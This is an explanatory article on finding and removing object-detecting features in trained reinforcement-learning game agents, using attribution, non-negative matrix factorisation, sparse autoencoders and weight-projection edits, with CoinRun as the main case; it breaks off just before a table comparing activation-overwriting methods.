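# Removing a trained reinforcement-learning agent's response to particular objects by editing its network

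## What does it mean to make a trained agent ignore an object?

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward when it succeeds, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Many such agents learn to play video games from the picture on the screen, and after training they respond consistently to objects in it. In CoinRun, a simple side-scrolling game, a trained agent jumps over the buzzsaws between it and a coin.

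In 2020 a group of researchers took one such agent, identified a part of its neural network that responded to buzzsaws, and changed by hand the weights that carried that part's output to the rest of the network. They did no further training. The buzzsaws were still drawn on the screen exactly as before, but the edited agent ran into them much more often than the original did, though far from every time. Here, *blindness* means that an edited agent fails, partly or completely, to react to an object that is still visible.

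### The network and its two outputs

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which in these games is a 64 by 64 pixel image, and takes one action. The *policy* is the network's rule for assigning a probability to each available action. The program then draws the next action at random according to those probabilities. The 2020 CoinRun agent had nine actions, of which six were movements or jumps and three did nothing.

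The same network also computes a *value function*, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come from the present situation. "Discounted" means that a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, as in CoinRun, a coin 100 steps away counts for about 0.90 of a coin collected now, and a coin 500 steps away for about 0.61. Since the coin is the only reward in the game, the value function is in effect the estimated probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay.

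Both outputs come from a convolutional network. The image enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and each convolutional layer produces new grids from the previous ones. The layer computes each number in a new grid by multiplying every number in a small patch of the previous grids by a learned weight, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. Each new grid is a *channel*, and each number in it is an *activation*. A channel uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to buzzsaws can do so wherever a buzzsaw appears, and the location of its high activations corresponds to the buzzsaw's location in the image.

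Each layer computes many channels, each with its own weights. The CoinRun network has 16 channels in its first convolutional layer and 32 in each of the other four. Each activation in the third layer is a weighted sum of 800 numbers, taken from a patch of 5 by 5 positions in all 32 channels of the second layer. Training sets the weights, so researchers have to work out afterwards which channel, or weighted combination of channels, responds to something a person would recognise, such as a buzzsaw. Such a channel or combination is a *feature*, and a set of connected features and weights that together produce a behaviour is a *circuit*.

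A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but it computes new activations for every image. A researcher can therefore disable a feature by changing some weights once, or by overwriting some activations each time the network runs.

The CoinRun network has five convolutional layers, with four pooling steps between and after them that each halve the height and width of the grids. Three dense layers follow, in which every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer. The last dense layer has ten units, one for the value and nine for the policy. The network has no memory of earlier frames, so its response to a buzzsaw depends only on the current frame.

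### How training produces a reaction to buzzsaws

The CoinRun agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. Training alternates between playing and adjusting. The current policy plays many copies of the game for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm then works out for each action an *advantage*, the amount by which things went better or worse than the value function had predicted. The basic ingredient is

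$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V(s_t)$ is the value estimate for the situation at that step. Suppose that the coin counts as 1, that the value estimate stands at 0.94, and that the agent jumps into a buzzsaw. The level ends, no reward arrives and none can follow, so $\delta_t = -0.94$. If the agent had cleared the saw and the estimate had risen to 0.95, $\delta_t$ would have been about $+0.01$.

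PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A clipping rule takes away the incentive to move any action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically a fifth, in one round. At the same time the algorithm reduces the squared error of the value estimate. When one network supplies both outputs, training maximises a single combined objective,

$$L = L^{\text{policy}} - c_1 L^{\text{value}} + c_2 S,$$

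in which $S$ is a bonus for keeping the policy varied enough to explore, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the relative weight of the terms. Methods of this type go by the name actor-critic: the policy is the actor and the value function the critic.

A CoinRun agent learns to avoid buzzsaws only because hitting one ends the level and forfeits the coin; the reward itself doesn't refer to buzzsaws. Detecting buzzsaws helps the network predict and prevent that loss. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that learn from images usually share parameters between the policy and value function in practice. What the network learns for one output can then help the other, but optimisation is harder because the two objectives can push the shared weights in different directions. Editing a shared layer can therefore alter both outputs. Only the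 policy picks actions during play, but the value function is still a convenient readout because it drops when something on the screen makes failure more likely.

The agent trained for about 2 billion time steps, and by the end it failed roughly 1 level in 200. This low failure rate makes it easy to notice in the later experiments when an edit causes even a modest number of new collisions.

### CoinRun, Maze and Heist

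Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to measure whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right. The hazards between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching a hazard kills the character. There are also boxes that the character can pass or stand on. A level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The view stays centred on the character, and the shades of two small squares in the top left corner show its horizontal and vertical speed, so the agent needs only a single frame to choose an action.

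A program generates every level from a random seed, so the supply of training levels can be unlimited. In the same work, agents trained on only 100 levels finished over 99% of those but about 67% of new ones, while agents trained on an unlimited supply finished about 98% of new ones. An agent that has memorised 100 levels has little need to detect buzzsaws, so it may have no buzzsaw detector to remove.

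The other two games belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. (Procgen also contains a revised CoinRun without the speed squares, but the 2020 edits used the original.) In Maze, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right through a random maze, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, to reach a piece of cheese. Unlike a buzzsaw, the cheese is the source of the reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained on mazes that always had the cheese in or near the top right corner.

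Heist is a maze game in which a gem sits behind locks of three colours. The matching keys are scattered around the level, and the top right corner of the screen shows which keys the player holds. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, used Heist because an object's importance changes during play. The agent needs the blue key first, then the green key, then the red key, and then the gem. The thesis used PPO to train a small network with five convolutional layers, modelled on the CoinRun agent's.

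### Ablation of a network and ablation of a method

An *ablation* disables part of a trained network to see what changes. The word comes from brain research, where it means removing or destroying tissue to learn what the tissue did. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) applied this to a robot controller trained by reinforcement learning to guide a metal loop along a bent wire. They divided the neurons of one layer into ten groups, set the weights and biases of one group at a time to zero, and compared the controller's output with the original output.

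In machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" usually removes a component of a *training method*, trains a new network without it and compares the scores. Schulman and colleagues did this with PPO's clipping rule. On a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, averaged over seven simulated robot tasks, training with clipping scored 0.82, and training with neither clipping nor a substitute penalty scored −0.39. The comparison supports including the rule in the training method, but it doesn't show what any single weight in the resulting networks does. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such experiments, which mostly justify design choices, from zeroing weights in a finished network, which aims to show how the network works inside. It separates both from pruning, which also deletes weights, but to make a network smaller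 and reduce the computation it needs.

Removing a component from a trained network differs in practice from training a network without it, because a network trained without the component can learn to do the same job another way. An already trained network has no chance to adapt after an ablation, so its failures reflect what the removed weights were contributing when they were removed.

### Hiding, retraining and editing

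Ablation is one of several ways to stop an agent from reacting to a buzzsaw. The easiest is to keep the buzzsaw in the game, still deadly, but not draw it. The network is unchanged, but it receives no information about the buzzsaw, so no part of it can detect one. The CoinRun researchers used a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws as their benchmark for complete blindness to them. Buzzsaws are also occasionally hidden in ordinary play. In one failure of the unedited agent, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw. The agent, which has no memory, drifted too far to the right in mid-air, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late to avoid.

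Retraining the agent in a version of CoinRun with harmless buzzsaws would probably also stop it from jumping over them, since jumping would no longer bring it extra reward. But further training can change any weight in the network. The agent might keep its buzzsaw detector and lose only the link from detector to jump, or it might lose both, and we couldn't tell which from its behaviour alone.

An edit changes only numbers in the network that the researcher chose beforehand, and leaves the picture as it is. It is much more informative about the network than changing the picture, but also much easier to get wrong, because the researcher must first identify which numbers matter.

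One reason to make such edits is to remove an unwanted response. In some mazes, for example, the maze agent walks past the cheese to the corner where the cheese was during training. Mini and colleagues point out that behavioural tests alone can miss such a tendency, because an agent may look well trained until circumstances change. If the tendency can be traced to a particular part of the network, a researcher could in principle reduce it there without retraining the agent.

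The other reason, and the main one in the CoinRun work, is to test a claim about what a feature detects. If a feature detects buzzsaws, removing it should increase deaths by buzzsaw and leave deaths by other causes about the same. Lesion studies in neuroscience use the same reasoning, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes them as the counterpart of ablations in networks. If damage to a region produces a deficit, researchers infer that the region is involved in the lost ability.

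"Involved" is a weak claim, and the second half of the prediction strengthens it. In the wire-loop controller, Lillian and colleagues found that removing a group of neurons pushed the robot's movement in one direction whatever the image showed. A game agent with a constant pull to the right would also hit more buzzsaws, but this would not show that it had lost a buzzsaw detector. So besides counting buzzsaw deaths, researchers have to look for *side effects*, meaning any change in behaviour other than the loss of the targeted response. The fewer side effects there are, the greater the *specificity* of the ablation.

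The two purposes have different standards for success. If the goal is to remove the response, the edit has failed if the agent still dodges half the buzzsaws. But for someone testing a claim about a feature, the same result can be good evidence that the feature carried part of the information. It can also be a sign of *redundancy*, meaning that the network has another way to detect buzzsaws.

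## How do researchers find the part of the network that detects an object?

The CoinRun network has 144 channels across five convolutional layers, and none is labelled as a buzzsaw detector. The researchers narrowed the search to the third layer, which they called 2b. Its channels seemed to mark where objects were on the screen. Channels in earlier layers responded mostly to particular arrangements of colours, while those in later layers combined several objects in ways the researchers couldn't decipher.

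They had also designed the network to make the search easier. They started from a standard architecture, cut the number of convolutional layers from 12 to five, and removed the shortcuts that let information skip layers. Cutting layers seemed to help most, because it concentrated the object detectors in layer 2b. With 12 layers, the detectors were spread over several layers, among features that were much harder to interpret.

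Layer 2b produces 32 grids of 32 by 32 numbers, or 32,768 activations, for each observation. Each activation depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the 64 by 64 image, so it can reflect a nearby buzzsaw but not the layout of the whole screen. The researchers first worked out which activations affected the value estimate, then looked at what in the image triggered them.

### Dividing the value estimate among activations

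Let $A(x)$ be the activations of layer 2b for an observation $x$, and let $F$ be the part of the network that computes the value from these activations, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. An *attribution* assigns each activation a share of this value. One simple method is to multiply each activation by its gradient, the rate at which $F$ changes as that activation increases.

The simple method can fail because the gradient only describes small changes around the current point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and the method gives $x$ no credit for the rise.

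Their own method, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient over the whole path from a baseline to the current point. The CoinRun researchers used a baseline at which every activation in the layer is zero. The share of activation $a_i$ is then

$$\text{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ scales all the activations together, from zero at $\alpha = 0$ to their actual values at $\alpha = 1$. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying it by $x = 2$ gives 1, the full rise.

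An example with two activations also shows how the method divides credit. Suppose that $F = a_1 a_2$, with $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 3$. The gradient with respect to $a_1$ is $a_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ along the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying by $a_1 = 2$ gives a share of 3. The gradient with respect to $a_2$ is $a_1$, which equals $2\alpha$ along the path and averages 1. Multiplying by $a_2 = 3$ gives a share of 3 again. The shares sum to 6, the value of $F$. Gradient times activation would assign $3 \times 2 = 6$ to each activation, for a total of 12, which is twice the value of $F$.

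Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness: the shares always sum to the difference between the output at the current point and the output at the baseline. In CoinRun they sum to $V(x) - F(0)$. In practice the researchers approximated the integral by evaluating the gradient at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. (A plain average over those ten points would give 3.3 for each activation in the product example, so the sum is only roughly right.)

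$F(0)$ was about the same size as the average value estimate. A positive share can therefore be read as raising the estimated chance of reaching the coin above its ordinary level, and a negative share as lowering it. The researchers could have used the same method on any of the nine policy outputs, but they concentrated on the value function.

Completeness still allows different ways of dividing the credit, though. If $F$ is the smaller of two numbers, and the numbers are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective, but they prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

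### From attributions to a handful of features

A division of one value among 32,768 activations is still too detailed to read. The researchers condensed it in four steps:

1. They let the agent play and saved a few thousand observations, spaced out so that they weren't near-copies of each other.
2. They computed the attributions at layer 2b for each observation. At every position in the grid this gives a list of 32 numbers, one per channel. With 3,000 observations there would be about 3 million such lists.
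3. They split every list into its positive and negative parts. For instance, (0.02, −0.05, 0) becomes (0.02, 0, 0) and (0, 0.05, 0).
4. They stacked all the lists into one large table $M$ and applied *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which looks for a small number of patterns that the lists have in common.

NMF approximates the table as a product,

$$M \approx W H,$$

in which no entry of $W$ or $H$ is negative. $H$ has one row for each pattern, and each row contains 32 weights, one per channel. Such a row is a *direction*: it defines a feature as a weighted combination of channels. $W$ gives the amount of each pattern in each list. Since nothing can be negative, patterns can only add up and never cancel, which tends to give patterns that stand for separate parts. It is also the reason for the third step, as NMF can't handle a table with negative entries.

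The table doesn't record which position a list came from, so a buzzsaw on the left of the screen and one on the right contribute to the same direction if they affect the same channels. Researchers choose the number of directions. The CoinRun work used four in one illustration and eight when comparing networks.

Most of the resulting directions put nearly all their weight on a single channel. So in this network, NMF mainly picked out the few channels that mattered most. (This also simplifies the edit, since projecting out such a direction is almost the same as switching off one channel.)

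The researchers first tried NMF on the activations themselves, which also gave meaningful directions. But a network can respond strongly to things that have little bearing on success, and many of the 16 directions they found responded to walls, steps, the ends of platforms, or the edge of the screen. When they factorised attributions instead and asked for only four directions, they got directions that responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and anything moving right, whether the agent or an enemy. An activation that is large but hardly changes the value gets a small attribution, so it has little influence on the factorisation.

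However, because the selection relies on the value estimate, it could easily miss a feature that strongly affected the agent's jumps but had little effect on that estimate.

### Naming a feature

A direction is just 32 numbers, so someone has to work out what it detects. For each direction, the researchers found the observations and positions where its activation was highest, cut out the corresponding patches of the image, and wrote a label by hand. These patches are called *dataset examples*. The researchers limited how many could come from one position to get some variety.

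What a feature detects can also depend on position, because the agent and the two speed squares always appear in the same places on a CoinRun screen. The researchers therefore made a second version that showed the strongest example for each position separately. This showed that the coin feature also responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when the agent was moving right at full speed. Removing the feature labeled "coin" could therefore also remove some information about speed.

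Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the CoinRun work, later described another problem with such labels in an online comment. One feature was labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all of its dataset examples contained buzzsaws. In ordinary play, though, the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. Dataset examples are the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that gives a small weight to buzzsaws and a larger one to platforms might reach its highest activations only when both are present, so every example would show a buzzsaw.

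Removing that feature could change how the agent handles platforms, which is a serious problem for an edit. A second direction in the same set was labeled only "buzzsaw obstacle". Two of the 16 labels mention buzzsaws, which suggests that layer 2b didn't keep all its information about them in one place.

Researchers can try to see what a feature responds to more directly by constructing an image that strongly activates it. Gradient-based feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase a chosen activation. It often produces recognisable textures and objects for networks that classify photographs, but for layers beyond the first in the CoinRun network, it produced clouds of colour. The results did not noticeably improve when the researchers shifted the image slightly between steps, penalised extreme colours, changed the objective, or retrained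 the agent with randomly generated graphics for the game's objects.

The researchers' explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual skill. A network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels that never occurs elsewhere in the game, and this shortcut has unpredictable results on images unlike the game's. If so, the part of the network that "detects buzzsaws" is responding to a few pixels that usually belong to a buzzsaw in CoinRun.

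### When attributions mislead

As expected, buzzsaws mostly got negative attributions and coins positive ones. But in one of the researchers' illustrations, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Their best guess was that this comes from correlations in the game. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total on every training level, so nothing in training favors the first.

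Attributions were least orderly in unusual frames. In one frame, the network briefly responded to the crouching agent as if it were a buzzsaw, and most of the features had large positive and negative attributions at once. Much of the attribution lay outside the NMF directions. NMF weights every frame equally, so a few unusual ones barely affect which directions it finds, even though these are often the frames that someone studying a failure wants to understand.

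In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere other than the far right. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, reports a successful replication.

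According to a forum post by the user jbkjr about the same project, the 2020 CoinRun agent also ignored the displaced coin. That agent's network had a coin feature with a positive attribution, but coins and end walls always appeared together in training, so the positive attribution was compatible with an agent that was heading for the wall or just heading right.

The group then applied the CoinRun researchers' interface to levels with displaced coins. The coin mostly no longer received a positive attribution. The group also could not find a single feature specific to coins. Several features had coins among their examples, but in combination with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr called these results somewhat inconclusive.

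Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had objections to the analysis. One was that the 2020 agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares. The agent's observations therefore differed from those it saw in training by more than the coin's position.

He also noted that the group had used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. If the coin direction had a smaller attribution on those levels, NMF might not have selected it, even though it still existed and affected the value. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the altered ones.

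According to Hilton, even a real drop in the coin's attribution could have two explanations. The coin might activate the direction less in its new surroundings, which would be a change in the layers below. Or the direction might be just as active but affect the value less, which would be a change in the layers above. He expected a mixture of both and suggested checking. The difference matters for editing because an edit can remove the link from a feature to the rest of the network, but we can't learn from it whether the feature would have been active.

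For the published paper, Langosco and colleagues used a simpler map, the gradient of the value with respect to the pixels. They too had trouble with signs (buzzsaws sometimes came out positive), so they looked only at magnitudes. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They also found that the value function and the policy relied on different things. When they made the end wall passable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An attribution computed from the value function would have highlighted the wall, even though the policy didn't treat it as a destination.

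### Comparing images that differ in one object

Paired inputs avoid some of these problems. The researcher takes two images that are identical except that one contains, say, a buzzsaw, runs the network on both, and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

$$\Delta = A(x_{\text{with}}) - A(x_{\text{without}}).$$

Channels with a large difference in many such pairs are candidate buzzsaw detectors. In CoinRun's layer 2b, the differences can occur only at positions whose 24 by 24 pixel patch includes part of the buzzsaw, so researchers can easily check whether a candidate follows the buzzsaw around the screen. In their maze agent, Mini and colleagues identified channels that track the position of the cheese.

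This comparison is well suited to the fault Hilton described. If two images contain the same platform but only one contains a buzzsaw, a feature that detects only the platform responds about equally to both. The comparison also doesn't depend on the strongest examples, because the researcher chooses what changes between the images.

But a difference in activations only shows that the object affects that layer. Later layers may not use that information. Langosco and colleagues compared the network's output instead. Using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, they compared the average value estimate with and without a visible coin and found no discernible difference at any stage. Comparing activations in the same network could still have turned up channels that respond to coins, and someone who relied on that comparison alone might have edited a feature that hardly influences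 the value.

The method also requires versions of the same picture with and without the object. In a game this is usually easy, because the program can draw the level either way. With photographs or camera images, somebody has to paint the object out. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that altered images can look unnatural, and an output may then change just because the network never saw anything like them in training.

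### Sparse autoencoders

NMF with eight directions assumes that a few combinations of channels are enough, but a network may have many more features than channels. For example, two activations can represent three features if each feature corresponds to a different ratio between the two and the features rarely occur together. Researchers call this *superposition*. When it occurs, a single channel contributes to several unrelated features, so switching it off affects all of them.

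A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that tries to untangle such a mixture. It takes the activations of one layer as input, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations, and has to reconstruct the original activations from that list. The restriction is that only a few of the features may be active at a time. In the common "top-K" version, which *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied to a robot policy, the steps are

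$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad a = \text{TopK}(z, K), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $h$ contains the activations of the layer being studied. The encoder multiplies them by learned weights and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and the decoder uses the remaining numbers to compute a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the activations of the original network, which researchers can label with dataset examples and remove in much the same way as an NMF direction. In the robot study, the autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once.

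DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, tried this on game-playing agents. A deep Q-network estimates the discounted reward that would follow each possible action. It has no separate policy output, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. DuPlessie trained 24 such networks on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, for 20,000 games each. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. He then fitted an autoencoder to the second-to-last layer of each network. Each autoencoder took the layer's 512 activations as input and had 2,048 features, 50 of them active at a time.

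In a sample of 2,500 games, DuPlessie found that about 70 to 85% of the features never became active. He cites earlier work in which dead and almost never active features together made up as much as 10 to 50%. In 17 of the 24 cases, the autoencoder had fewer live features than the original layer had units. The live features share 50 active places on each frame, so if there are between 300 and 600 of them, each is active on roughly 8 to 17% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

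He suggests that the game may not need more features. In support, he reports that the best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, while the worst tended to have very few or very many. But the curve was fitted to just 24 networks and explains only about a third of the variation in scores.

Dead features can also come from the training of the autoencoder. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a dead feature receives no gradient on its encoder weights, so ordinary training can't revive it. Researchers have tried resetting the weights of dead features periodically, or adding a term to the objective that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The same paper reports that 50 to 95% of features go unused in many networks, especially in vision and biology. It traces this to a small number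 of activations that are large for every input, which make most features permanently inactive before training begins. If the Ms. Pacman networks have such activations, the number of live features may depend more on them than on how many things in the game are worth detecting.

DuPlessie found most of the live features with a suitable frequency interpretable, but a large minority were not. One interpretable feature was active on about 8% of frames, most strongly when the player was leaving the bottom right corner with a power-up. Removing it made the network rate moves down and to the right more highly, so the feature had been steering the agent away from a corner it had just cleared. Another feature was active in two situations, when the player was on the way to a power-up and when there was a ghost to eat. A shortage of features doesn't seem to explain why the autoencoder merged these situations,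 since it had well over a thousand to spare.

Like NMF on activations, an autoencoder finds features in a layer whether or not the agent acts on them. Researchers still have to remove a feature or compute its attribution to learn whether it affects the agent's behavior. The University of Cape Town thesis also trained autoencoders on its Heist agent, whose single channels were particularly hard to interpret.

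### Does the search depend on varied training levels?

The CoinRun researchers suspected that they had found interpretable features only because the agent had trained on so many different game levels. According to their *diversity hypothesis*, varied training data are generally both necessary and sufficient for a network to develop interpretable features, and the variety has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features. CoinRun randomises where objects go, and the interpretable features in layer 2b locate objects. The graphics and the rules of movement are always the same, which may explain why features in the lower and higher layers are harder to interpret.

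The researchers expected interpretable features to form only if the training levels were varied, because an agent can otherwise memorise the levels. Variety can't guarantee an interpretable feature, since the object also has to matter for the task, but they expected it to be enough in most cases.

To test this, they trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They used the attribution method to find eight features per agent. Two researchers then independently judged what share of the features was interpretable, based on whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. The table gives the average over the two agents for unseen levels. For the features, it gives the average and range over the four pairs of agent and judge.

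| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so even those trained on few levels had learned to play them. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly during play, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. The network's features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

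The trend is clear, but the individual judgements are very noisy. For one of the agents with 100 levels, one judge rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The researchers acknowledged that the judges, who weren't told the number of levels, could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value graphs. They also acknowledged selection bias, because they stopped the evaluation once the trend seemed clear to them. They called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judges also saw only features that NMF had picked out, so a low score could mean either that the network had no interpretable features or that NMF had failed to isolate them.

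The failed feature visualisations count somewhat against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Retraining with randomly generated graphics should have added variety in visual detail, but the constructed images were no clearer. The researchers concluded that what counts as enough variety may depend on what the task requires. An agent that can do the task with a crude shortcut may keep using one however varied the graphics are.

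Later work provides mostly indirect evidence about the hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. So a little variety in the right respect can change which object an agent responds to, but they didn't assess whether the coin feature became easier to interpret. DuPlessie's agents are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the autoencoders found some readable features even though Ms. Pacman doesn't generate new mazes at random. But the clearest of these features concerned one particular corner of the maze, which is roughly what we would expect under the hypothesis when the layout hardly varies. Such a feature is less useful for an edit meant to remove the response to an object wherever it appears.

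## How is a feature removed once it has been found?

A search produces a direction, which is a list of weights, one per channel. To remove the feature, the researcher has to stop the signal along that direction from reaching the rest of the network. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what they replace the signal with.

An invented example with two channels shows the differences. Suppose the two activations at one position in the image are (2, 1) when there is a buzzsaw and (1.4, 0.2) in the same frame without it. The buzzsaw then adds (0.6, 0.8), which is a fifth of (3, 4), so an ideal search would find the direction $v = (3, 4)$.

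### Changing the next layer's weights

The CoinRun researchers made a permanent edit. From the direction $v$ they built the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^T}{|v|^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged, and $|v|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $v$. Multiplying the activations $a$ by $P$ subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest:

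$$Pa = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{|v|^2}\, v .$$

For $v = (3, 4)$, $|v|^2$ is 25. With the buzzsaw present, $v \cdot a = 3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$, so $P$ subtracts $\frac{10}{25} \times (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Without the buzzsaw, $v \cdot a = 5$, so $P$ subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so their output can't depend on whether the buzzsaw is present.

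To apply $P$ without adding a step to the network, the researchers multiplied it into the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a. That layer reads a patch of 5 by 5 positions and has 32 channels coming in and 32 going out. Its weights, known as the *kernel*, therefore form 25 matrices of 32 by 32, one for each position in the patch. If $K_j$ is the matrix for position $j$ and $b$ is a constant that the layer adds (its bias), then the layer computes

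$$\sum_j K_j^T a_j + b$$

and replaces negative results with zero. The edit changes each $K_j$ to $P K_j$. Since $P$ is symmetric, $(P K_j)^T a_j = K_j^T (P a_j)$. The edited layer gives exactly what the original layer would have given if something had projected out $v$ first.

The simplest case is a direction with a single non-zero entry, called *one-hot*. With $v = (0, 1)$, $P$ keeps the first channel and deletes the second, so (2, 1) becomes (2, 0). The directions in CoinRun were close to one-hot, so the edit was nearly the same as setting 800 of the kernel's 25,600 weights to zero. In the invented example, deleting the second channel would leave some of the response, because the first channel would still take two different values, 2 and 1.4.

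The kernel is the same at every position, so this edit affects the whole image and can't exempt a particular buzzsaw. It also removes anything else the network encodes along $v$, such as the speed information in the CoinRun coin feature.

The edit also works only if the signal has no path around the edited kernel. CoinRun's network has no shortcuts past layer 3a, so anything the new kernel filters out cannot reach later layers. The maze agent's network has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, so the same signal would still pass through the shortcut if a researcher edited only one kernel. The researcher would have to change the activations themselves or edit every layer that takes them as input.

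Projecting out the same direction a second time has no effect, because the first projection already removed the component along it. A further round of editing therefore has to use a new direction.

### Negative values and the pooling step

The result (0.8, −0.6) has a negative entry. Layer 2b replaces every negative total with zero, so the layers above it never received a negative value from it during training. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a weight of −1 on the second channel. In normal play that channel can only lower the unit's total or leave it unchanged, but after the projection it raises the total by 0.6.

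A one-hot direction avoids this problem, but an almost one-hot direction only partly avoids it. For example, with $v = (0.1, 1)$, the activations (2, 1) become about (1.88, −0.19).

In the CoinRun network, an L2 pooling step between layer 2b and the next kernel replaces each group of four neighbouring activations in a channel with the square root of the sum of their squares. (Some versions average the squares instead, which only halves the result.) This also complicates the edit, because the researchers described $v$ as a direction in layer 2b, but the edited kernel receives pooled activations.

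For a one-hot direction, deleting the channel before or after pooling gives the same result, because pooling treats each channel separately. For other directions, the order matters. For example, if one of four neighbouring positions has activations (2, 1) and the other three have zeros, pooling gives (2, 1), and then projecting out $v = (3, 4)$ gives (0.8, −0.6). If the projection comes first, pooling squares the activations, which removes the minus sign and gives (0.8, 0.6). This has an overlap of 4.8 with $v$, compared with 10 before the edit, so pooling has restored almost half of what the projection removed.

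Projecting after pooling, as the CoinRun edit did, can leave part of the buzzsaw signal in place, because pooling can change the direction that marks a buzzsaw. Suppose one of the neighbouring positions has activations (4, 0) because of some other object. The pooled activations are then about (4.47, 1) with the buzzsaw and (4.24, 0.2) without it. The difference, (0.23, 0.8), no longer points along (3, 4), so projecting out (3, 4) leaves about a third of it. In CoinRun the near one-hot directions kept this error small, but anyone who uses the formula with a more mixed direction should find that direction in the pooled activations.

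### Overwriting activations while the network runs

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and change some activations each time the network processes an observation. The table shows how several such edits affect the invented example, assuming one observation in ten has a buzzsaw at this position.

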